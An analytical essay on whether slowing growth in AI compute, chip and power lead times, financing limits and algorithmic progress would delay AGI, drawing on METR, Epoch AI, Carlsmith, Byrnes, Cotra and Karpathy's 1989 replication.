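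| Horizon | Reliability | Return on extra compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | constant | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | constant | 4 years |
| One month | 80% | constant | 7 years |
| One week | 50% | diminishing | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after 2028. Suppose the slowdown cut the growth of the horizon to a quarter of its old rate. Progress that used to take one year would then take four, so each year of old-pace progress remaining in 2028 would add three years of delay. A model's horizon is shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, so the 80% horizon takes longer to reach one month. A one-year gap between the two dates on the old trend would become four years, which is roughly the difference between the second and third rows.

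A one-month horizon on software tasks is also not enough for AGI. An AI system could complete month-long programming projects half the time and still be unable to run a company, teach a class or do original physics. If AGI needs a longer horizon or much higher reliability, the model implies a delay of more than seven years.

Diminishing returns would lengthen the delay. The flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen data might mean that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. Every milestone would then need more compute, and more of the growth would have to happen in the slow period. The delay for a one-week horizon would rise from two years to seven. But the curve that implies this fits the 30 data points only slightly better than the straight line does, with an R² of 0.97 against 0.95, so a small disagreement about how to fit the data can change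 the forecast by five years.

Adding researchers to the model changes the result less. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let algorithmic progress depend on both experimental compute and staff, and give staff two thirds of the weight. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, which makes the resulting delay roughly a fifth shorter. The effect is small because OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year, far more slowly than its compute. If hiring slowed along with chip purchases, this reduction in the delay would disappear.

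### Reasons to expect a different delay

The main version of the model leaves out both human and AI labor, so in it even a million automated researchers would not speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on existing hardware, and they offer the model only for the period before one begins. If automated researchers can replace even part of the missing compute, the delays will be shorter than the model predicts.

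OpenAI also plans to spend far more than it planned to when the forecast came out. The headline of the article behind the forecast gave a bill of $350 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* gives an intermediate figure of $750 billion and attributes the increase to new agreements with cloud companies. The headline figure may not cover the same years as the later ones, but the plan has clearly grown.

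More spending shortens the delay, especially when compute is growing slowly. While compute grows 5x a year, doubling its compute puts a laboratory about 5 months ahead. Once budgets are flat and compute grows only because chips improve, at about 1.49x a year, the same doubling puts it about 21 months ahead.

But a bigger budget still produces a slowdown if it stops growing in the same year. The only yearly figures here are second-hand, from a news report quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*. In those figures, OpenAI's spending on research compute grows about 2.2x a year, from about $25 billion in 2026 to $121 billion in 2028, then hardly grows in 2029 and falls in 2030. If the July plan has a similar shape, the slowdown still starts around 2028, but at a higher level of spending.

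The horizon has also grown faster than the forecast assumed. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at about three months. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would double about six times between the forecast and 2029, when it was due to reach one month. At three months per doubling, six doublings take a year and a half, so the milestone would arrive in 2027, before OpenAI's spending slows, and the four-year delay would disappear. More distant milestones would still be delayed, but by less.

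At this faster pace, doubling every three months, the horizon grows about 16x a year. The model would have predicted only about 4x, because OpenAI's compute grew about 4x in both 2024 and 2025, a little faster than its long-run rate. Something besides the quantity of compute must have contributed. It may have been the spread of training methods that teach models to reason, which might be a one-time gain. If so, growth could fall back to the old relationship with compute. If new methods like this keep coming without a matching rise in compute, a chip slowdown would matter much less than Whitfill and colleagues expect.

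### How fast compute is growing now

The slowdown in the forecast hasn't reached the leading laboratories yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's total stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* show Anthropic's compute spending growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

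AI laboratories can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows only while other users still have a share for them to take. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples. They reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. If other developers also expand, the two companies will reach the limit sooner.

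New capacity has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023 during the rush that followed ChatGPT, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and buyers may be waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are also expanding. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025.

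Counting arithmetic operations may also understate how fast useful capacity is growing. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6x. Agents depend heavily on memory and on fast connections between chips, and newer hardware has improved both. The added capacity helps with research as well as with serving customers. Denain and Wu point out that much of the work in training a model by trial and error is running the model to produce attempts.

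A rough calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose effective compute grows 15x a year for two and a half more years, after which training compute grows 2.5x a year instead of 5x and algorithmic progress slows in proportion. If AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, it would arrive about two weeks late, because nearly all the growth would happen before the slowdown. If it needs a million times today's effective compute, it would arrive about two years late.

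### How long it takes to add chips and power

Each time laboratories want much more compute, they have to wait for something that takes longer to build. The table adapts late-2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The middle column shows how much a laboratory is investing in compute when each step becomes the main obstacle, not the price of the step itself.

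| What has to happen | Investment in compute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center | $10–30 billion | 1–3 years |
| Build a very large power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
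| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These are typical times, and actual times vary a lot. xAI built the first part of its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Meta expects to finish its 1.5-gigawatt Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting. Developers can save time by putting up several buildings at once, which is why Epoch AI chose an estimate near the low end for very large sites.

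Power plants are harder to speed up. The largest American ones have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI estimates two to three years, assuming that AI companies will find ways around some of the usual obstacles. A company can also spread its data centers over several regions and buy sites that already have a grid connection. Anthropic is doing this with five sites, which together will supply 1.43 gigawatts to its chips.

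Chip factories take longest. Upgrading one takes about two years, because the Dutch company ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver the main machines and staff then have to learn to run them reliably. A new factory takes about three years to build in the United States, and permits and planning can add more. Work on a factory meant to supply chips in 2030 therefore needs to be under way by about 2026. If chipmakers doubt that demand will last, they may start too late, and spending more in 2029 could not make up for the delay.

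Memory has become a larger part of the problem. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Like processors, memory is made in specialized factories, so a serious shortage would probably take about as long to relieve, with upgrades taking two years and new plants four or more.

Longer lead times postpone each new data center and also delay funding for the next, because investors want to see what one generation of spending earns before they pay for a much bigger one. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. On that basis, a laboratory would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030.

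That five-year delay is quite uncertain. The same essay later puts the increase at 8 months per tenfold step instead of a year, and Epoch AI considers 4 months plausible. Investors also haven't been as cautious as the argument requires. The projection started from OpenAI's compute growing 2.2x a year in dollar terms, but its spending has since grown about 3x a year. Even if lead times slow the growth of total compute, laboratories could keep increasing their training runs 5x a year for another year or two by taking chips away from other work. Some of those chips would have to come from experiments, so this would protect the next model but slow the development of later algorithms.

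### Whether the money will last

Money has been easier to get than power or factories. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. Lenders had committed much of it within a few months. About $35 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips and $15 billion for data centers.

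Anthropic didn't have to borrow most of this itself. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom, which profits from selling them, covers most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 8.5% interest on the part Broadcom doesn't back and 5.75% on the largest part it does. The unbacked part is also repaid last, so Anthropic's risk isn't the only reason for the higher rate. Still, lenders provided $4.5 billion on those terms. Broadcom and its partners hope to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing systems by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

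For now, the shortage is in the chips themselves. The biggest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, and this still wasn't enough to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year. When supply is this tight, part of any increase in OpenAI's budget goes to higher prices instead of more compute.

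Money could become the limit later in the decade. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would make them rely more on borrowing. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March but could run out of cash in 2028 on its own projections, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Those projections are unstable. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* shows that OpenAI's forecast of its 2028 cash burn rose from $11 billion to $47 billion and then $85 billion over about a year.

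Growth becomes harder once laboratories have used up the chips they can take from others. Epoch AI estimates that to keep their compute growing 4x a year after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for better chips. Doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring annual spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of current world GDP. Epoch AI thinks spending on that scale would be feasible only if AI were already making the economy grow dramatically faster.

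If it isn't, compute will keep growing, but more slowly. Even flat spending buys more chips every year, and the chips keep improving. So if compute sets the date, AGI either comes before growth slows or may take many years longer. On this view, the years around 2030 are unusually important, whereas Byrnes has no reason to expect anything special then.

### Losing Taiwan's chip factories

A war or blockade could cause a much sharper slowdown. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Published estimates of how long losing those factories would delay AGI are hard to find, but the lead times allow a rough calculation.

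Suppose chip production stops today and replacement factories take four and a half years. Laboratories could keep increasing their compute for about a year by taking chips from other users, since going from 20% of the world's compute to 80% is a fourfold increase. Their compute would then stay flat for three and a half years. If AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute and algorithms keep improving 3x a year, AGI would arrive about two years late. If algorithms also stopped improving, the delay would be three and a half years.

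Algorithmic progress wouldn't stop completely, because researchers could still run experiments on the chips they had, and TSMC's factories in Arizona would help a little. But new factories need time to reach full output, some old chips would fail in the meantime, and a war over Taiwan would probably disrupt much more than the chip supply. The calculation also assumes that AGI needs far more compute than laboratories have today. If AGI could run on one gaming GPU, as Byrnes guesses, the millions of AI chips already in data centers would be more than enough, and losing Taiwan's factories might not delay it at all.

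## Whether existing hardware would already be enough

The argument for a hardware overhang starts from the brain, which uses a limited amount of computation to do everything AGI would have to do. If existing chips can match the brain's computing rate, and some possible program would use them about as efficiently as the brain uses its own computation, only the program is missing. Each year spent looking for it would increase the number of AGIs people could run once they found it.

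Some people conclude that an early discovery would be safer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff because the overhang would be smaller. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that, because the overhang is already so large.

But "enough compute" can mean enough to run an AGI, to train it once, or to discover how to train it, and a developer needs all three. Comparisons with the brain are most informative about the compute needed to run an AGI and least informative about the compute needed to discover how to train one.

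### Compute to run an AGI

The usual starting point is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. His main method counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

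Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. In 2020, ten Nvidia V100 chips, at about $10,000 each, could already do 10^15. He cautioned that the science is unsettled, that the experts he found may have leaned toward low numbers, and that a real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

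Byrnes argued for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run, at human speed, an AGI with at least the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that engineers would have about three years to improve the program after it became widely known how to write it.

Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count but took the lower number of synapses and one operation per signal, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second. The RTX 4090 can do about 8 × 10^13. He also thinks the true requirement could be around 100 times lower, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't have to imitate its neurons. He compares imitating neurons to imitating an old game console in software. One programmer's near-perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo struggled on a 3-gigahertz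 PC, although the console ran at about 3 megahertz and PCs from the 1990s could run rougher imitations well. This shows that copying hardware in detail is wasteful, but not how wasteful copying neurons would be, and Byrnes says he offers the factor of 100 without justification.

His argument about memory is weaker. He guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB, partly by comparing what people know with the knowledge stored in GPT-3. A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB a second could read all of that 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books. An AGI near the new limit wouldn't fit in the card's 24 GB of memory, though Byrnes says the correction hardly changed his overall view.

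One commenter objected that the brain's connections are sparse, while graphics cards are fast only at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Filling the missing connections with zeros would raise the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP per second, and a model with 10^14 synapses would need about 100 cards just to read its memory fast enough. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 seems to do at least as much thinking per operation as the brain's language areas, so sparsity can't be saving the brain much computation. The commenter recalculated and found the two roughly equal.

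This dispute matters a lot for who could run an AGI but very little for when the first one arrives. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could therefore run 17 million brains at Byrnes's upper limit, 1.7 million at Carlsmith's central figure, and 17,000 at the commenter's figure.

Running an AGI becomes a serious problem only under much higher estimates of the computation it needs. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. At that rate, all of OpenAI's chips could match only 2 to 17 brains. They thought AGI might need far less or far more computation than the brain. They also estimated that chips were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most a factor of 100 in 15 years.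 On that basis, they gave a 16% chance that AGI would cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043.

They gave a separate 46% chance that the world would scale up chip and power production enough. This assumes that someone has already invented the algorithm, found a way for it to learn quickly, made it cheap to run and built good robots. They thought manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, but nearly impossible if it needed a billion.

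Multiplying the probabilities of all ten of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's steps gives 0.4%. Leaving out the two hardware steps gives 5.4%, so hardware reduces the probability about 14-fold. But they were asking when AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. If a laboratory had a single AGI that cost $10,000 an hour, it would fail their test but still count as AGI in the sense used here. Their estimate is therefore mostly about how long AGI would take to spread through the economy.

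The hardware each copy needs about three years after the first AGI is a better test of how much compute it takes to run one than the first AGI itself, whose developers may not have had time to make it efficient. If each copy still needs thousands of GPUs by then, Byrnes is wrong that AGI can run on a gaming PC. He thinks this would most likely happen because researchers missed some principle that makes the brain efficient and used more chips instead.

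### Compute to train it once

Training a model usually takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

For the brain, the obvious comparison is with growing up. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years, or a little under a billion seconds, does about 10^24 FLOP in total. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 to train, or roughly 20 such lifetimes, and Grok 4 took about 500. The other estimates give very different totals:

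| Computing rate (FLOP per second) | Estimate | 30 years of computation | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end | 10^22 FLOP | 50,000 times less |
| 10^14 | Byrnes, upper limit | 10^23 FLOP | 5,000 times less |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, central | 10^24 FLOP | 500 times less |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high end | 10^26 FLOP | 5 times less |
| 10^21 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high end | 10^30 FLOP | 2,000 times more |

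Even at the top of Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computation, developers have already used more computation on a single model than a person's brain performs in 30 years, and they still don't have AGI. Someone who believes in an overhang would say they are using the wrong algorithm. But a newborn's brain is also the product of a very long search by evolution, and a developer starting from scratch may need additional computation to replace some of that search.

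Byrnes takes the growing-up comparison almost literally. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects the right algorithm to reach human level with a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Training PaLM, a large Google model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. One RTX 4090 could do a thousandth of that in about a year.

His limit of 10^14 FLOP per second can't support a claim that strong. Twenty years at that rate is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 25 times too much. He also needs much of the unproven factor of 100, or an algorithm that learns from less experience than a person does.

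Byrnes discusses training briefly in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, pointing out that raising a child into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, had estimated the same ratio at several hundred million for AI, apparently by extrapolating from language models. If a year of work takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP, training would take about 1/8,000 of Grok 4's training compute at Byrnes's ratio, and nearly 2,000 times Grok 4's at a ratio of 300 million.

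Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the gap. He mentions, without endorsing it, the possibility that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before that. If so, the huge ratio for AI reflects the most efficient way to train a large model, and a developer in a hurry could stop much earlier. He doubts that this explains most of the gap.

Training at the brain's speed would also take 20 years. A developer could use more chips to run the program faster, but this helps only if it can also get experience faster. Reading is easy to speed up, but learning to manage a company or run a laboratory may mean waiting to see what happens. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 40% chance that anyone would find a way for AGI to learn faster than people by 2043, assuming that the basic algorithms existed.

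### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's bioanchors model, the 2020 forecast with a median of around 2050, built on the work of Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. It estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six interpretations of how much compute "trained" the brain, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight, for a total of 90%. The remaining 10% covered the chance that all six were too low.

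The table gives her medians and weights, taken from Epoch AI's summary. Her figures assume 2020 algorithms, so they can't be compared directly with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improved 3x a year after 2020, Grok 4's 2025 training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The last column shows how long reaching each anchor from there would take if effective compute kept growing 15x a year.

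| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Years after Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain growing up, to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | already passed |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 2.5 |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 3.3 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 4.6 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | 6.7 |
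| Evolution: all animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 10.1 |

"Feedback" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It would take more for a model learning to plan a career than for one learning to finish a sentence. Cotra considered this amount her largest source of uncertainty.

The waits at the bottom of the table are much too short to believe. Growth of 15x a year for ten years would require training runs about 12 million times the size of Grok 4's, and compute growth will probably slow long before then. The waits also assume that the gains from better algorithms apply fully to training AGI.

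For the evolution anchor, Cotra supposed that at any time there were about 10^21 ancestors with nervous systems, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. Their total computation over evolutionary history is 17 orders of magnitude above the simple calculation of 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years. This is an odd estimate for one training run, since most of that computation happened in animals that contributed nothing to the human brain. Karnofsky defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most criticisms of its details but still found it useful for setting limits on AI timelines.

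By August 2022, Cotra had moved her own median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI to 2040. Her reasons in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) included a lower bar for what counts as transformative and the possibility of training on short tasks.

Scott Alexander quantifies Cotra's error about algorithms in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected algorithms to improve about 30% a year, and by Epoch AI's figures they improved about 200% a year. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7x a year instead of the 3.6x she expected. By the simple formula for slower growth, that difference alone shortens a 30-year wait to about 16 years, which moves the forecast from 2050 to 2036. Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, gives 2030 with the corrected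 numbers.

Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers had no benchmark for it that they could improve on directly. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

The anchors also have problems. Cotra judged that 2020 algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. David Schneider-Joseph pointed out, in a comment Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, that she based this estimate partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

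Alexander replies to such doubts that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with feedback over hours or days would barely change the forecast. He admits this may have been luck. The corrected model can't be called a success yet, because its new date hasn't arrived. The retrospective shows that effective compute grew faster than Cotra expected, but not how much of it AGI needs.

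Grok 4 does count against her lifetime anchor. If the conversion to 2020 terms is roughly right, developers have exceeded that figure about twelvefold without getting AGI. This doesn't refute Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a different algorithm.

A system that started from random settings and reached human level with less than 10^24 FLOP would prove, or nearly prove, him right about training compute. A smaller success, such as a program that learned language from as little speech as a child hears, would be strong evidence in his favor. Proving him wrong is harder, because even if language models reach AGI at 10^29 FLOP, a method that needs far less compute might remain undiscovered.

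### Compute to discover how to train it

Existing hardware could be more than enough to train and run AGI but far too little to find the algorithm. Suppose the right algorithm needs 10^24 FLOP to train, 500 times less than Grok 4 used, but researchers have to try 100,000 wrong versions at full size before they find it. The search would then take 10^29 FLOP. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need about six years to do this if they ran at 30% of their top speed and did nothing else. Ten times as many chips would need a little over seven months.

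In this example, the chips needed to train and run AGI already exist, but a shortage of chips still delays it by more than five years. Someone who looked only at the final training run would wrongly conclude that hardware had caused no delay.

But the example assumes every test has to be full-sized. If a test at a thousandth of the size could separate good ideas from bad, the same search would take about two days. If a full run took only a thousandth of PaLM's compute, as Byrnes's claim implies, even full-sized tests would take less than a week. His view that toy models are enough is therefore at least consistent with his low estimate for training. If he is right, testing would take almost no compute, and the delay would come from finding the right idea.

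The evolution anchor makes more sense as an estimate of the compute needed to find a design for AGI than of the compute needed to train one. Evolution produced a vast number of nervous systems and preserved the ones that worked. Repeating that process would take 10^41 FLOP, or trillions of years on OpenAI's chips, so AGI is possible only if researchers search far more cleverly. They almost certainly can, because they can understand why a design failed and change many parts of it at once, but nobody knows how much compute this saves.

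Byrnes thinks researchers could avoid nearly all of the search that evolution did. In *Foom & Doom 1* he points out that the brain's design has to fit in the rather small genome, and that evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. He accepts that evolution tuned some of the details, but he expects that a small team could get them right with some trial and error. The size of the genome is good evidence that the algorithm is short, but finding a short algorithm can still take a very long search.

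The history of the search for the algorithm will be the strongest evidence of whether hardware delayed it. If a university group or a startup finds the algorithm on a few hundred GPUs, which Byrnes considers quite plausible, then hardware was not the bottleneck. But if several groups had the idea years earlier and dropped it because it did nothing impressive at the sizes they could afford, then hardware did delay AGI, even if the finished system runs on a gaming PC.

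## What past AI progress depended on

Inadequate hardware delayed at least one important idea in AI by about two decades. Neural networks could learn from examples in the 1980s, but most AI researchers ignored them until 2012.

### Neural networks from 1986 to 2012

Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connections to reduce that error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method in 1986, and three years later LeCun and colleagues used it to read handwritten zip codes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two early AI researchers, had already objected that computers were too weak for large neural networks, according to Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)*.

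In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition contest and won by a wide margin. Like LeCun's, it was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image. The main difference was size. LeCun's network had 9,760 parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and it learned from 7,291 images of digits. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs. Its training took less than a week on two gaming graphics cards.

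Training LeCun's network took roughly 6 × 10^10 arithmetic operations, and training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17. LeCun's workstation trained his network in three days. At that speed, it would have needed around 60,000 years to train AlexNet.

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which made graphics cards much easier to use for this kind of work. The ImageNet photographs followed in 2009, and in 2011 a Swiss laboratory was winning contests with DanNet, a similar network trained on graphics cards. So researchers lacked affordable hardware for about 18 of the 23 years between LeCun's network and AlexNet. After that, a lack of data or of some of the ideas delayed them by five years at most.

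A twofold or tenfold loss of compute today would delay progress by a few months. The eighteen-year delay was far longer because LeCun was short of compute by a factor of about 8 million, and training compute only doubled about once a year between his network and AlexNet. At the recent rate of 5x a year, closing the same gap would take ten years.

### Modern methods on a 1989 computer

AlexNet also used some newer ideas, and researchers could have tried several of them in 1989. In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tested how much such ideas would have helped. He rebuilt LeCun's network and trained it on his laptop in 90 seconds. The original images have apparently disappeared, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the original paper.

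He then added modern methods one after another without enlarging the network. Each of the first five rows below includes the changes above it.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 |
| Modern formula for scoring errors in training | 87 |
| Modern optimizer, which sets the size of each adjustment | 72 |
| Extra training images, made by shifting digits by a pixel | 43 |
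| Dropout and a simpler activation function | 32 |
| 1989 methods with seven times the data | 54 |
| Modern methods with seven times the data | 24 |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorize its examples. Together, the modern methods eliminated about 60% of the errors. They made training take almost four times as long, but LeCun's workstation could still have finished in under 12 days, so a lack of ideas, rather than hardware, delayed this improvement.

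Karpathy soon ran out of ideas that worked at this size. Some of the most important later inventions, such as residual connections, mostly help much larger networks. A tiny Transformer he built for images did worse than the 1989 design. He concluded that he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. Using more data would also have required a bigger computer, or much more time. His run with the old methods and seven times the data processed about 30 times as many images as LeCun's, which would have taken the workstation three months.

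Karpathy also knew in advance which changes were likely to work. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find them by trial and error, at three days per attempt. Forty failed attempts would have taken four months, compared with an hour on Karpathy's laptop. A slow computer can therefore delay the discovery of an idea even if it can run that idea.

This was a very small experiment, so a difference of five errors could easily be chance. Karpathy also seems to have chosen his changes while watching the test errors, which would make the final score look slightly better than it should. Neither problem is big enough to explain a 60% cut in errors, but reading digits is a much narrower problem than AGI.

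### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it saves, rather than by counting errors as Karpathy did. In a study that Cotra relied on, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The usual figure for language models, a gain of 3x per year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho and colleagues. Their estimate amounts to a total gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill, who also worked on the time-horizon forecast, thinks the true total may be ten times smaller, because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms and a statistical fit can confuse the two. His critique, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, would lower the yearly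 gain to roughly 2x.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *The Price of Progress*, tracking what it cost to run models on standard tests from April 2024 to late 2025. For the best-value models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Cheaper chips and price competition between companies caused part of that fall. To remove these effects, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a yearly fall by a factor of about 3.

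| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to predict text equally well | 2.8x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Computation to run a model with a given test score | 3x |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | All software progress, including data | 10x (2x to 50x) |
| MIRI | Compute for later models to match earlier ones | 60x |

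One of the two figures near 3x is for training models and the other is for running them, so neither confirms the other. A developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, for instance by training a small model for longer.

The result also depends heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31x a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7x. Perhaps the first model to reach a new level is usually inefficient, and the easy savings come soon afterward. If training works the same way, this pattern and distillation would together explain some of MIRI's 60x.

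Estimates also differ in whether they include reasoning models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that switching to these models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, although they cost much more to run. According to Epoch AI, relaxing some statistical assumptions can also change certain estimates nearly tenfold.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated improvements in training text from improvements in the model to measure how much progress came from better data. They used model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and datasets ranging from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in 2019 to the carefully filtered text of 2025. They call it the "naive interpretation" that most progress from 2019 to 2024 was just better data engineering. Even if that is right, compute could still have been important,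 because developers now filter text with classifiers trained to predict which data will improve a model, and they need training runs to find out which data does.

The projected time for a given improvement depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. If training compute grows 5x a year, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute takes 3 years if algorithmic efficiency grows 2x a year, and 1.2 years if it grows 60x.

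### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find the inventions that make up the 22,000x. They took a small modern Transformer, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM, the type of network that many language models used before the Transformer, gives 21.7x, but the improvements combined gave only 7.9x. Published estimates for better data, text encoding and one other design change bring the total to about 76x, which leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

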